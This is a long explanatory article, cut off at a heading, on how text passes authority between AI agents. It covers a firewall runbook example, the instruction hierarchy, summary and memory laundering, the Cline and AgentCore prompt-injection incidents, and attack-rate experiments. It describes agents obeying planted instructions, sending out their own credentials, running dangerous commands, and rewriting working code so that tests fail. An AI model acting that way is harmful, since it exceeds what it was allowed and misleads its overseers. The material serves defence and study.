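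Finding a difference is good evidence of influence, but finding none is much weaker evidence that there is no influence. If 300 independent runs with a page never produce the firewall change, the true rate for that page is probably below about 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). That figure applies only to that page, with one alarm and one state of the servers. The documentation agent could write endless other pages, and one of them might cause the change every time. Goguen and Meseguer describe each noninterference claim as an infinite set of equations, and a team can check only finitely many of them.

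A proof has to be based on the structure of the system rather than on how well a particular model behaved in trials. Dongol, for instance, proves results about agents whose plan is fixed before they read any untrusted text, and assumes the attacker can choose when the model obeys.

### Three harder cases

Suppose the documentation agent corrects a port number, which tells programs where on a server to find a service. The deployment agent then uses the new number to check that the upload service is running. The edit affects a privileged action, but it isn't an escalation, because documentation is meant to record where services run. It might be one if the deployment agent used the number to decide which port to open in the firewall, because the same edit would then determine which traffic can get in.

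Researchers disagree about cases like this one. Dongol compares the real agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan and uses untrusted text as data, but never obeys it. Suppose an invoice contains an instruction to pay Mallory instead of Bob. Under Dongol's criterion, this payment is acceptable, because the reference agent would also pay Mallory if the invoice's payee field named Mallory. A second payment is not acceptable, because no invoice could make the reference agent send one. Ji and colleagues include exact values in their definition, and they count it as an attack when a planted message changes which guest gets access to a house. Dongol's approach fits the port number if the company intends to take port numbers from the documentation. If it doesn't, the plan is at fault, and the comparison won't reveal the problem.

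In the second case, the documentation agent adds "restart the service first" to the upload procedure. This may be good advice, since restarts often help, but a restart interrupts every customer who is uploading at the time, and the people who run the service normally decide whether that is acceptable. Adding the step counts as escalation if the agent came up with it, but not if an engineer made the decision and the agent only wrote it down.

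Someone could object that the company knew runbooks contain steps, so by allowing the agent to edit them, it also entitled the agent to choose the steps. This is reasonable if the company knew that another agent would carry out the steps without review. Otherwise, the objection is inconsistent with Chen and colleagues' distinction between storing text and letting it influence an action. In many companies, nobody will have considered whether permission to edit runbooks extends to influencing another agent's actions, and this can't be settled by applying the test.

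The third case is an outdated page. An engineer approved a restart command in March, the servers changed in June, and in July the command shuts down the wrong machine. Replacing the page would change the result, so the page does influence it. But the documentation agent recorded a decision it was entitled to record, and it made no new decision in June. This is a maintenance failure, not an escalation, though the damage may be just as bad. It would be different if the deployment agent could only read the page in March and gained permission to act on it in June. The page would then have become dangerous, like Tymshare's compiler, because somebody added a permission elsewhere.

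### Is it horizontal or vertical?

The escalation can be called horizontal because neither agent manages the other. The documentation agent gains the use of something in another domain without becoming an administrator, much as the bank customer did by opening a stranger's statements. Each agent can also change things the other can't (pages for the documentation agent, servers for the deployment agent), so their permissions have no clear order. Goguen and Meseguer's account of security levels allows for such cases, where neither level is above the other.

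A documentation agent's influence over a deployment agent could also count as vertical escalation, because access to live infrastructure is more dangerous than access to documentation, and most companies guard it more closely. Ji and colleagues describe the confused deputy problem on Android phones as a low-privilege app using a higher-privilege one, which also sounds vertical. If the documentation is stored on servers that the deployment agent administers, that agent could rewrite the documentation too, so its authority would include everything the documentation agent can do, as root's includes an ordinary user's.

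"Horizontal" describes the running example better than "vertical" because the deployment agent has no control over the documentation. "Vertical" would be more accurate in a company where the deployment agent administers everything. The counterfactual test gives the same result in both cases, but the label can affect what a security team looks for. In the running example, a search for agents that have gained administrator rights would find nothing.

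### Collusion and stolen credentials

Collusion also involves two programs, but each supplies a permission the other lacks. In Ji and colleagues' Android example, one app can read the user's Gmail credentials and another can reach the internet, so the first passes the credentials to the second, which sends them out. The deployment agent doesn't need any of the documentation agent's permissions, because it could already switch off the firewall rule, and the runbook only gave it a reason to do so.

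Lateral movement is the usual term for an intruder's progress from one machine to others, often with stolen passwords or keys. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists token theft and the confused deputy as separate threats to agents. In token theft, the attacker copies a credential and uses it from somewhere else. With a confused deputy, someone manipulates how an agent uses its legitimate authority. A company can cancel a stolen credential, and it may notice requests from an unfamiliar computer. But in the running example, the requests come from the usual agent on the usual machine, and if the company issued that agent a new key, the agent would use it to follow the same runbook.

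## Why do permission checks and model training let it through?

Two safeguards could have stopped the runbook from causing the firewall change: the permission check on the deployment agent's request and the agent's training in which text to obey. Both can work as designed and still let the change through.

### What the firewall checks

The request to switch off the upload rule goes through a check like this:

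| Part of the request | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The deployment agent's credentials | Are they genuine and still valid? | Yes |
| The action, switching off a rule | May this agent do this? | Yes |
| The target, the upload rule on the live servers | May this agent change this resource? | Yes |

All three answers are correct. The request has no field for the runbook or for the ticket behind it, so the firewall can't take them into account.

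A company could require proof of approval as well as valid credentials. Zhu and colleagues tested a gate that accepts a protected action only with such proof. Enough of the designated approvers must sign, and their signatures must be genuine, recent and tied to that exact action. When the proof was invalid, two models still requested the action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials, but the gate blocked it every time. The gate did accept a false claim signed by a compromised approver, because a signature shows who approved a claim but doesn't prove that the claim is true.

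A gate that requires two approvers out of three forces an attacker to compromise two of them only if honest approvers never sign an unsupported claim. The test agent in the running example is honest, but by reporting that the procedure works, it effectively signs off on the customer's wrong guess.

### The instruction hierarchy

The permission check doesn't take into account the reasons for a request, so a lot depends on which text the deployment agent will obey. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the instruction hierarchy, the order of priority that OpenAI trains into its models. System messages from the model's provider come first, followed by developer messages from the company that built the application, user messages, and finally tool output, which includes web pages and files.

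They define the order with sets. B₀ contains every response the model could give, and Cᵢ contains the responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting from the top. Then, for each role in turn,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have a response in common, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

In other words, the model follows a lower-ranking instruction if it is compatible with everything above it, and ignores it if it isn't.

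Suppose the developer message tells the deployment agent to restore failed services, consult the runbook and never delete customer data. If the runbook contained an order to delete the customer database, the agent should ignore it. But the line about the firewall doesn't conflict with anything in the developer message, so the agent has no reason under the hierarchy to reject it.

OpenAI's published rules for its models are stricter than the formula, because they give tool output no authority of its own. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) mentions this rule but adds that agents may still follow tool output if none of their instructions cover the situation. For example, an agent may try the fix that an error message proposes. A company that tells its agent to consult the runbook has also arguably given the runbook some authority.

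### How agent software assigns roles

The agent framework, not the model, decides which role each piece of text has when it puts together the context window. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines how 12 agent programs do this, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It describes each source of text by its content, role and scope. The scope can be a single session, a whole project or everything one person works on.

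The deployment agent's context window might look like this:

| Text | Role | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | System or developer | The model's provider and the company |
| Project instruction file | User or higher | Anyone who may edit the file |
| Alarm about failed uploads | User | Monitoring software |
| Runbook page | Tool | The documentation agent, based on a customer's ticket |
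| Test report | Tool | The test agent |

A text's role depends on how it arrived, which may have little to do with who wrote it. Li and colleagues found that memory files often rank above tool output. Seven of the 12 programs also give the highest role to the names and descriptions of skills, which are short instruction files for particular tasks. If the company turned its runbook into a skill, the skill's description could move from the lowest role to the highest, even if the documentation agent had written all of it.

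Li and colleagues call it context privilege escalation when an attacker's text moves to a higher role or a wider scope. They demonstrated it in all 12 programs, and some makers, including those of Codex and Gemini CLI, have since released versions that reduce the risk.

The hierarchy depends on correct labels because the model has no separate record of where the text came from. It has learned to give more weight to text labelled as a user's, whoever wrote it. Training the model to follow the hierarchy more reliably therefore also makes it obey mislabelled text more reliably.

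Chen and colleagues recommend that people analysing an incident identify the exact step at which text changed its role. In a system like the running example, the change can happen when an agent summarises text, saves it to a file, retrieves it from shared memory or delegates a task.

### Summarising

The support agent's summary turned a customer's guess into a diagnosis. Agents also summarise their own work, because their context windows fill up. In a step called compaction, the framework prompts the model for a summary, deletes most of the history and runs the agent from the summary.

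*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the prompt that Codex uses to get a handoff summary for another model. The prompt calls for the progress so far, key decisions, constraints, the user's preferences and the next steps, but not for who made a decision or imposed a constraint. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as a new text in another voice, which can change what seems settled and how cautious the next agent should be.

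*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tests whether such summaries contain permissions that nobody gave, even without an attacker. Each task came with a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do, and the agent that continued the work knew the task only from the summary. In one case, Ben Mehta had approved a rename and then withdrawn his approval, but the summary still listed him as having approved it, with a condition attached. The next agent went ahead with the rename in two of four runs, and in none of four when Chu replaced that sentence with neutral filler.

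False permissions were rare, appearing in 0.1% of one small open model's summaries and 1.3% of another's. These are minimum figures because Chu's AI readers examined only the summaries that a simple program had flagged. Invented restrictions, such as a nonexistent approval requirement, were somewhat more common, at 1.2% and 2.4%.

The sources of the false permissions are more worrying. Of the 42 that Chu traced, 21 followed a remark by someone with no authority to approve anything, such as a comment that changes to scheduled jobs didn't need approval. Another 18 followed a withdrawn approval. A customer's guess could become a permission in the same way.

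An agent has little chance of noticing such an error later. According to *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), an agent can't tell after compaction which entries record something that happened and which the summariser inferred. The researchers traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them the agent was carrying out an entry in the summary. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) adds that compaction is harder to police than long-term memory. Memory software selects what to store, so developers can add a check at that point, but a summariser has to process the whole context window.

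### Saving to a file

The documentation agent saved its new line in the runbook. The company's version history would probably show that the agent changed the line, and when. It wouldn't show what the agent had read beforehand, so the record of this step wouldn't link the change to the customer's ticket.

Saving text can also give it more authority, because agents treat files with certain names as instructions. Claude Code reads instructions from CLAUDE.md, and Codex reads them from AGENTS.md. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) explains that a coding agent adds the contents of AGENTS.md to its prompt at the start of a session and keeps them there throughout. The agent can also write the first version of the file itself. AGENTS.md is also the main file governing an agent's behaviour in OpenClaw, another agent program, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that agents can modify their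 own configuration. An agent with permission to edit such a file can therefore write instructions for every agent that loads it. If the company lets the documentation agent edit all the text files in a project, this probably includes AGENTS.md, which looks like ordinary documentation to a person setting permissions.

It can be hard to tell which of these files are in effect. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists several places where Claude Code looks for them, from an organisation-wide policy down to individual subfolders. Files in subfolders load only when the agent works there. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md, so a developer who adds a private CLAUDE.local.md to a project can silently stop it from reading AGENTS.md.

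### Retrieving from shared memory

Many agents also keep long-term memories, short notes that they can search in later tasks. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to the source of a claim when an agent saves it as a memory. The test used pairs of conversation histories containing the same claim. In one history the user stated the claim, and in the other it came from a source without the authority for its later use, such as a third party's report. Both histories could produce the same memory, such as that the user lives in Seattle, but only the user's own statement should let an agent update the user's profile.

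In tests of seven sets of instructions for writing memories, each used with seven models, 48 of the 49 combinations produced at least some memories that implied more authority than their source had. On average, this happened to 17.8% of the claims from sources without authority. The one exception, with GPT-5.5, had saved none of those claims. A claim could gain authority this way even if it was true and contained no hidden instructions.

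When agents share a memory, such an error affects all of them. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists 193 threats to systems like this. One concerns scratchpads, the running notes in which an agent records its reasoning, actions and results. If several agents share a scratchpad, a false entry looks to the next agent like an established fact or a step that has already succeeded.

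Another threat arises when agents store their memories in one database without separate namespaces (areas reserved for each agent). If two agents save their notes under the same name, such as "chat_history", one agent's notes can end up in the other's prompt. Nguyen and colleagues write that this separation is "frequently neglected for convenience", but they don't give figures. They compiled their list of threats in March 2026 with the help of generative AI and had an expert review it, so it covers what could go wrong but doesn't measure how often it does.

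Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE-Guard*, ran experiments on agents with both private and shared memory. If the system promotes a note from one agent's private memory to the shared memory, other agents can retrieve it in later tasks, even if they have never exchanged a message with the agent that wrote it. A defence that inspects only messages would miss this. Promotion therefore extends the writing agent's reach to every agent that reads the shared memory.

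Their guard checks a memory when an agent saves it, when an agent retrieves it, when the system promotes it and when another agent reuses it. To see how much each check contributed, they removed one at a time while some of the agents planted misleading memories. With all four checks, 0.9% of the other agents' final answers both drew on a planted memory and failed the task. Removing the promotion check raised the figure to 14.5%, and removing any other check did less harm. The promotion check probably matters most because promotion turns one agent's note into something that everyone can use. However, the guard received feedback during the test on which answers were correct. Most companies wouldn't have that feedback, so 0.9% is probably optimistic.

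### Delegating to another agent

An agent that delegates a task usually writes a new description of it, and the receiving agent may never see the text the description is based on. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen et al., 2026) found that delegated text can gain the authority of a user's request, and that the receiving model is then more likely to obey it.

Services can also lose the origin of a request. Nguyen and colleagues describe frameworks in which one plugin passes a task to a second, which passes it to a third. The service at the end of the chain receives only the framework's identity, so it can't determine which plugin started the request. Similarly, when several agents share a database key, the log attributes everything they do to that key, and an investigator can't work out which agent made a suspicious query.

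### Broadcast and peer-to-peer messages

In the running example, each agent reads only what it needs. The company could instead have put all four into a group chat. AutoGen, a framework for multi-agent systems, offers a chat in which every participant sees the whole history. In a group chat of n agents, each message enters n − 1 other context windows, while a peer-to-peer message enters only one.

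This suggests that broadcasting is more dangerous, and some evidence supports that. In the simulations in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), unsupported claims spread least when the agents formed a ring, more when every agent could talk to every other, and most when a few well-connected agents passed messages on to many others. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) also reports that planted content spreads more readily through shared memory than through separate memories.

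But a claim sent through peer-to-peer messages often has to pass through several agents to get where it is needed, and each may rewrite it. In a group chat, the deployment agent would have seen the support agent's original summary and might have noticed that the advice came from a ticket.

Zhu and colleagues' experiments suggest that rewriting a message matters more than the route it takes between agents. They first varied the route while keeping the final message the same, and none of 27 comparisons across four models showed a large effect, defined in advance as at least 10 percentage points. When the agents along the way could rewrite the message, 10 of 27 comparisons showed a large effect, though no route was reliably safer across the models. This suggests that a company should worry about how many times its agents rewrite a claim as well as how many agents receive it.

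The layout also affects how easily people can investigate. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) contrasts free conversation between agents, in which they may accept each other's errors as true, with fixed message routes, which are easier to audit. Even with fixed routes, a filter has to cover every field of a message, because an instruction might be outside the main text. *MESA* (2026) points out that a diagram of the routes shows which messages are possible, but not which ones affect the result.

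### Would better models solve this?

Models are getting better at resisting planted instructions. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against a second model that wrote conflicting low-priority messages and kept revising them to find ones that worked. A small program then checked whether GPT-5-Mini had followed the higher-priority instruction. After training, it resisted 88.2% of attacks that human testers adapted to it, up from 63.8%. Its answers did slightly worse in comparisons with an older model's, winning 66%, down from 71%. The leading models of late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-5-Mini and may resist more attacks, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one to succeed.

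This training doesn't help much with text that is simply false. The hierarchy determines which instruction prevails when instructions of different priority conflict (*IH-Benchmark*, 2026). A false statement of fact isn't an instruction, so there is no conflict to resolve.

The hierarchy can give a wrong document more influence over agents. Xu and Wu built 40 small software projects with outdated instruction files. For example, a file might ask for one way of reporting errors while all the existing code used another. They asked Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, to add a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests failed in 17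 of those runs.

The models were recent and had noticed, or could easily have noticed, the problem. Xu and Wu's explanation is that the models had been trained to rank instructions above tool output, and the file arrived as an instruction while the code arrived as tool output. In support of this, when Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's own instructions that gave existing code precedence over documentation, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Claude Code also showed some judgement without that sentence, since it followed the file less than half the time when choosing how to store amounts of money.

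The added sentence worked because the agents could compare the file with the code. A more capable deployment agent could similarly check the disk before changing the firewall, which would have prevented the accident in the running example.

But sometimes an agent has nothing to check a claim against. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the agent saw the same text whether a claim was true or false, so no model could have told the difference from that text alone. Changing the information about the source only made the models more or less willing to act, whether or not the claim was true. When a verified identity was attached, for instance, Nemotron went from acting on half of the false claims to acting on none, but it also acted on true claims 57 percentage points less often. A deployment agent that has only the runbook and the test report likewise can't tell a true claim from a false one.

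## What has gone wrong in real systems?

Parts of the running example have already happened. At the software company Cline, an agent that handled bug reports probably gave an outsider the means to publish an unauthorised release. At Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an old wiki page. Researchers have shown that an attacker who tricked one agent on an AWS platform could take over the customer's other agents. But no agent in these cases changed infrastructure because of another agent's documentation.

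### Cline: from a bug report to a software release

Cline makes an open-source coding agent that developers install as a code editor extension or a command-line program. People report bugs by opening issues on the project's public GitHub page. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added another agent, based on Claude Code, to read and respond to each new issue.

Like the support agent in the running example, this triage agent read whatever the public wrote and had few permissions on the project. It could read the source code and reply to issues, but it couldn't change the code and had no credentials for publishing a release. But it could run commands on the temporary machine that GitHub started for each issue. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, found that anyone with a GitHub account could exploit this by planting instructions in an issue. When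 Khan tried it in a copy of the project, the agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, followed the planted instructions every time.

GitHub runs jobs like this as workflows, which are automated series of steps. Another of Cline's workflows published an experimental version of the product every night, and it did have publishing credentials. The two workflows shared a build cache, which stores software components so that each build doesn't have to download them again. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that any workflow in a project can use this cache, even one that doesn't explicitly use caching. An outsider who got the triage agent to run commands could therefore leave altered components in the cache. The nightly workflow would later run those components, giving them access to the publishing credentials.

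In the diagram of reach, this is an arrow from the triage agent to the release workflow. The agent's direct authority covered little more than replying to issues, but its reach included publishing software to Cline's users. A review of the agent's permissions on the project would have missed that connection.

Separating experimental (nightly) releases from regular ones didn't help much either. The workflow for regular releases didn't use the cache, but Khan points out that the nightly workflow's credentials could publish regular releases too. The marketplaces for editor extensions tie credentials to a publisher, not to a single product. On npm, the registry that distributes the command-line program, Cline used the same package for both versions.

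Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline didn't fix it until Khan published it 39 days later. The two accounts of what happened fit together as follows:

| Date | Khan's account | Cline's account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub and by email | Confirms the report through GitHub |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan sends three more messages and gets only a ticket number | No mention |
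| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw | Cline removes the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and starts replacing credentials |
| 10 February | Someone anonymous claims to have working credentials, and Khan forwards the claim to Cline | No mention |
| 11 February | Cline assures Khan that it has revoked all the old credentials | No mention |
| 17 February | Cline tells Khan that the assurance was wrong | Someone publishes an unauthorised release at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, and Cline replaces it at 11:23 a.m. |

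Khan's and Cline's accounts don't contradict each other on any date, but Khan's is less flattering to Cline. In its post-mortem, Cline says it deleted the wrong npm token on 9 February and left the exposed one active. Its staff then checked npm's management page, which listed no active tokens, but that page didn't show the exposed one. The post-mortem doesn't mention that Cline had received a warning a week before the release, but in a message to Khan on 17 February, Cline admitted that it should have investigated the warning more carefully.

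The release did little damage, though the attacker could have used the same credentials to publish something much worse. The only change was an added command that installed OpenClaw, the agent program mentioned earlier, on the user's computer. OpenClaw is a legitimate product, but these users hadn't asked for it. The security company StepSecurity estimated about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline published a clean version, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The number of people affected may be lower, because one person can download a package several times and automated systems download packages too.

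The intruder probably, but not certainly, got in through the triage agent. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February, which suggest that somebody had tampered with the cache. Khan calls the triage agent the most obvious way in but says it's unclear whether the intruder used it. Cline attributes the release to the triage flaw but doesn't trace the theft of the token step by step.

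If the triage agent was the entry point, the case matches the running example in several ways. An agent read text from the public and wrote to a place that a more powerful process read from. That process then did something that neither the agent nor the person who filed the issue had the authority to decide. The case also passes the counterfactual test, because a different issue would have led the release workflow to run different code.

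In the second half, by contrast, the shared item was code, and an ordinary workflow ran it without a model having to read anything or treat it as true. The case is therefore good evidence that reach matters and that a shared store can connect two jobs that look separate, but it provides no evidence about whether a deployment agent would follow a misleading runbook.

The attack also ended with a stolen credential, which Cline could cancel. Cline correctly replaced the tokens for its editor extensions on 9 February, and nobody published an unauthorised version of those extensions. In the running example, replacing the deployment agent's key would have no effect. Cline had also told Khan that its maintainers had to approve regular releases, but the intruder bypassed that approval by using the token to publish directly to npm.

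Cline has since removed its AI triage workflows and stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials. It concludes that an agent that reads text from the public and can use a command line effectively gives every GitHub user command-line access.

### Amazon: advice from an outdated wiki

The problem in the Amazon case began with documentation, as in the running example. It became public in March 2026 as part of a dispute over a larger set of outages. Roytburg (2026) summarised the dispute for Fortune in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*.

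The Financial Times reported four high-severity incidents on Amazon's retail website in a single week. One was a six-hour outage that kept shoppers from checking out, opening their account information or seeing prices. The newspaper also saw two versions of an internal document for a meeting about the incidents. The earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter, but somebody removed that reference before the meeting.

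Amazon disputes much of this. It describes the meeting as a routine weekly review and the incidents as separate, unrelated problems. It says only one of them involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says that its cloud business, AWS, wasn't involved, and that the Financial Times has corrected some of its initial claims.

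Neither Roytburg's article nor Amazon specifies which incident the old wiki page's advice contributed to. It could have been the six-hour website outage or something much smaller, although the article's headline blames the advice for the website's crashes.

Amazon also argues that the cause of this incident was "unrelated to AI", because its systems let an engineer's error affect more than it should have. That is only a partial explanation. Weak safeguards can make an error more damaging, but the engineer still acted on wrong advice from an AI tool. Amazon's statement gives no details of what the wiki contained, what the tool recommended or what the engineer did, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

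Other internal documents suggest that Amazon's managers did see a connection with AI. According to CNBC, whose reporting Roytburg also cites, senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff that best practices and safeguards for generative AI weren't fully established. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the store. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Treadwell's plan and Amazon's denial could be consistent, for instance if the friction applies to every change in those parts, whether or not AI was involved.

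The incident resembles the running example fairly closely up to the last step. A page of documentation was wrong, a model turned it into a recommendation, and someone with authority over a live system acted on it. But a person carried out the change, only one AI tool was involved, and Amazon gives no indication that an agent wrote the page. Nobody attacked the system either. An outdated wiki page is a maintenance failure rather than an escalation, like the restart command that was correct in March and wrong by July.

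The case does show that having a person check the advice before making a change isn't always enough. The tool "inferred" its advice from the wiki, so the page may never have recommended what the engineer did. Unlike the reviewer at AWS who rejected a step involving a nonexistent log file, Amazon's engineer evidently didn't recognise the mistake, and may have had no reason to suspect that the wiki was out of date.

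### AgentCore: one role for many agents

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an AWS platform on which customers run their own agents. On 8 October 2026, the security research group Zenity Labs published an attack that started with one agent and spread to others. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Zenity's researchers built a simple agent that could make web requests, then asked it in a chat to fetch its own temporary credentials and send them to an outside server. The agent did so, and the credentials also worked on the researchers' own computer.

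The credentials belonged to a role, which is a set of permissions that AWS attaches to an agent. The default role covered all of a customer's AgentCore resources in the same AWS region, so the damage could spread beyond one agent even though each agent runs in its own small virtual machine.

If the company in the running example had used a role like that, the documentation agent would have had these permissions of its own:

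| What the default role allowed | What the documentation agent could have done |
|---|---|
| Calling agents meant only for internal use | Given the deployment agent a task directly |
| Reading other agents' private conversations | Read what customers told the support agent |
| Changing other agents' memory | Put a false procedure into the deployment agent's memory |
| Downloading other agents' program files | Copied their source code |
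| Retrieving stored keys for connected services | Taken a key that another agent uses |

An attacker hardly needs a misleading runbook when agents have permissions like these. The AgentCore case is therefore mainly a contrast to the running example. Its danger came mostly from the shared credentials, and someone who reads the default role's permissions can find it, whereas no single agent's permissions reveal the danger in the running example.

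One part of Zenity's demonstration did involve shared context. The researchers altered the long-term memory of other agents so that they would take instructions from a web page the attacker controlled. Those agents would then misuse their own permissions, as the deployment agent does. The false memories outlast stolen credentials, which expire after some hours, and users go on talking to what looks like their company's usual agent. Still, the attacker could write to those memories only because the default role allowed it.

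Before Zenity criticised these roles, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had warned that the roles AWS's setup toolkit created automatically were a significant security risk. For example, an attacker who could read an agent's memory could extract sensitive conversations with its users.

AWS took months to change the default. According to Zenity's timeline, which Cornelißen reproduces, the researchers reported the theft of credentials on 25 December 2025 and the broad role on 12 January 2026. In February, AWS made the credentials harder to steal from newly deployed agents. It closed the first report in April as "informative", and the role's permissions were still the same on 22 June. By 29 September, the role no longer let an agent call other agents, read private conversations or access AWS's store of secrets. Zenity doesn't know when in those three months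 AWS made the change.

AWS denies that this is a vulnerability, and a spokesperson called it "expected and documented behavior". AWS has a point, because customers could always have given each agent its own narrow role, which would have confined the damage to one agent. AWS also now states in its documentation that the automatically created roles are for development and testing, according to *AgentCore or AgentSore*, an analysis by the security vendor Mitigant. But AWS added that note only after researchers had disclosed the problem, and a customer who accepted the default role and missed the note would have been just as exposed in a live system. AWS then narrowed the role, which suggests that it also saw room for improvement.

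### Why a closer match could stay hidden

Shared files can also connect two agents that have no common role. In September 2025, Johann Rehberger's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, published on Embrace The Red, showed that coding agents working on the same project can change each other's settings. An attacker who misleads one agent can therefore use it to loosen the restrictions on another.

Rehberger, Zenity and Khan were looking for flaws, and the Amazon incident became public because journalists obtained internal documents. A case like the firewall change would be less likely to become public in either way, because it can happen without a product flaw that a researcher could report to the maker, and it may cause no outage that customers notice. In the example, uploads failed both before and after the change.

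The company's own engineers might not recognise it either, because their logs and the runbook's version history would show only permitted actions. An engineer who found the open firewall could reasonably blame a bad runbook or a faulty deployment and close the case without opening the customer's ticket. A shortage of public reports is therefore only weak evidence that such incidents are rare.

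## How often does it work in experiments?

Real incidents show that text can carry influence from one agent to another, but not how often this works. Experiments can measure that, at least in parts. For a customer's ticket to get the firewall rule switched off in the running example, three things have to happen:

1. **Entry:** the customer's text gets into something an agent reads.
2. **Handoff:** an agent passes the claim on, and it still misleads after the rewrite.
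3. **Action:** an agent with the necessary permissions acts on it.

Most experiments test only one or two of these links, so their success rates often measure different things.

### Unlocking a door

Ji and colleagues demonstrated the problem in AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which agents broadcast messages to one another. A user installs a search agent from an outside source. The search agent has no access to the door lock, but it has hidden instructions to ask for the front door to be opened before every search. A lock agent receives the broadcast and unlocks the door.

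Text planted in a search result can get a non-malicious search agent to make the same request, in which case the attack covers all three links. Ji and colleagues also built working attacks in the standard version of AutoGen and in AIOS-MetaGPT, where agents message each other directly.

This is a demonstration, not a rate. It proves that one agent can get another to use a tool it lacks, but Ji and colleagues don't report how many attempts succeeded. (Their defence, SEAgent, blocked every attack in their benchmark tests.)

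### Planted text in logs

Agents that handle IT incidents read error logs, which often contain whatever a visitor typed. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider could exploit this. They ran a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site, each managed by an agent running GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. An automated tool sent the sites faulty requests that contained a false diagnosis and a harmful repair, such as going back to an old software version with a known flaw. The resulting errors set off an alert, and the agent began to investigate.

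In 180 trials, the agents chose the attacker's repair about 90% of the time. Trials in which the planted text never reached the agent counted as failed attacks. The rate was lowest on the hotel site, at 82%, because an outsider could only plant text in the web addresses recorded there, and the addresses' encoding garbled it. GPT-4.1 chose the attacker's repair in 84% of trials, compared with 96% for GPT-4o.

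The attack depended on the false diagnosis. When Pasquini and colleagues tried ten ordinary prompt injections on the social network instead, none worked, and the agent recognised the text as malicious about half the time. The agents tended to add true details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the server software. No second agent read their reports in this study, but such details would make a false claim more convincing to one that did.

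Both models are old by now. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) ran a similar test in April 2026 on eight models, most of them newer. Each model had to debug cloud systems using application logs, error reports, software build output, account activity records, and logs from AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs on demand. Of the 42 test texts, 32 contained a planted command presented as a fix and 10 were harmless.

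Each model processed every text five times under each of three sets of instructions, for 160 attack runs per set. In active mode, the instructions allowed the agent to run commands to investigate and fix problems. In passive mode, they told it to report its findings and fix nothing. A third set urged it to make fixes directly. The test software intercepted the commands, so none did any damage.

| Model | Ran the planted command, active mode (95% interval) | Ran any dangerous command, active mode | Ran a dangerous command on harmless texts, active mode | Ran the planted command, passive mode |
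|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% (79.9–91.2) | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% (45.7–61.7) | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% (44.5–60.4) | 62.5% | 2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% (25.9–41.0) | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% (10.4–22.2) | 57.5% | 4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% (7.3–17.9) | 42.5% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% (4.9–14.2) | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
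| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% (0.0–2.3) | 19.4% | 0% | 0.0% |

LogJack tests only the action link, because Shah put the texts in the records and no other agent rewrote them. The first column also understates the effect of the planted text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it ran a dangerous command of its own in 19.4% of the attack runs and never did so with the harmless texts. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless texts as on attacks. Some of the harmless texts were reports of incidents that had already been fixed, included to see whether a model would repeat the old repair, which is dangerous even without an attack.

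The intervals in the table are probably too narrow because they treat the 160 runs as independent, although the runs used only 32 different texts. GPT-4o resisted one crude attack in all five runs and followed another, which cited an invented company procedure, in all five. A different mix of texts could therefore have produced quite a different average.

Shah also tested guardrails, which are filters meant to detect malicious text. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged one of the 32 attacks, and Google's Model Armor flagged none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI flagged one attack and one harmless text. The AWS guardrail has no score because it doesn't inspect the results of tool calls. According to Shah, the filters did detect the same planted text without the surrounding log formatting.

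### Planted text in documentation

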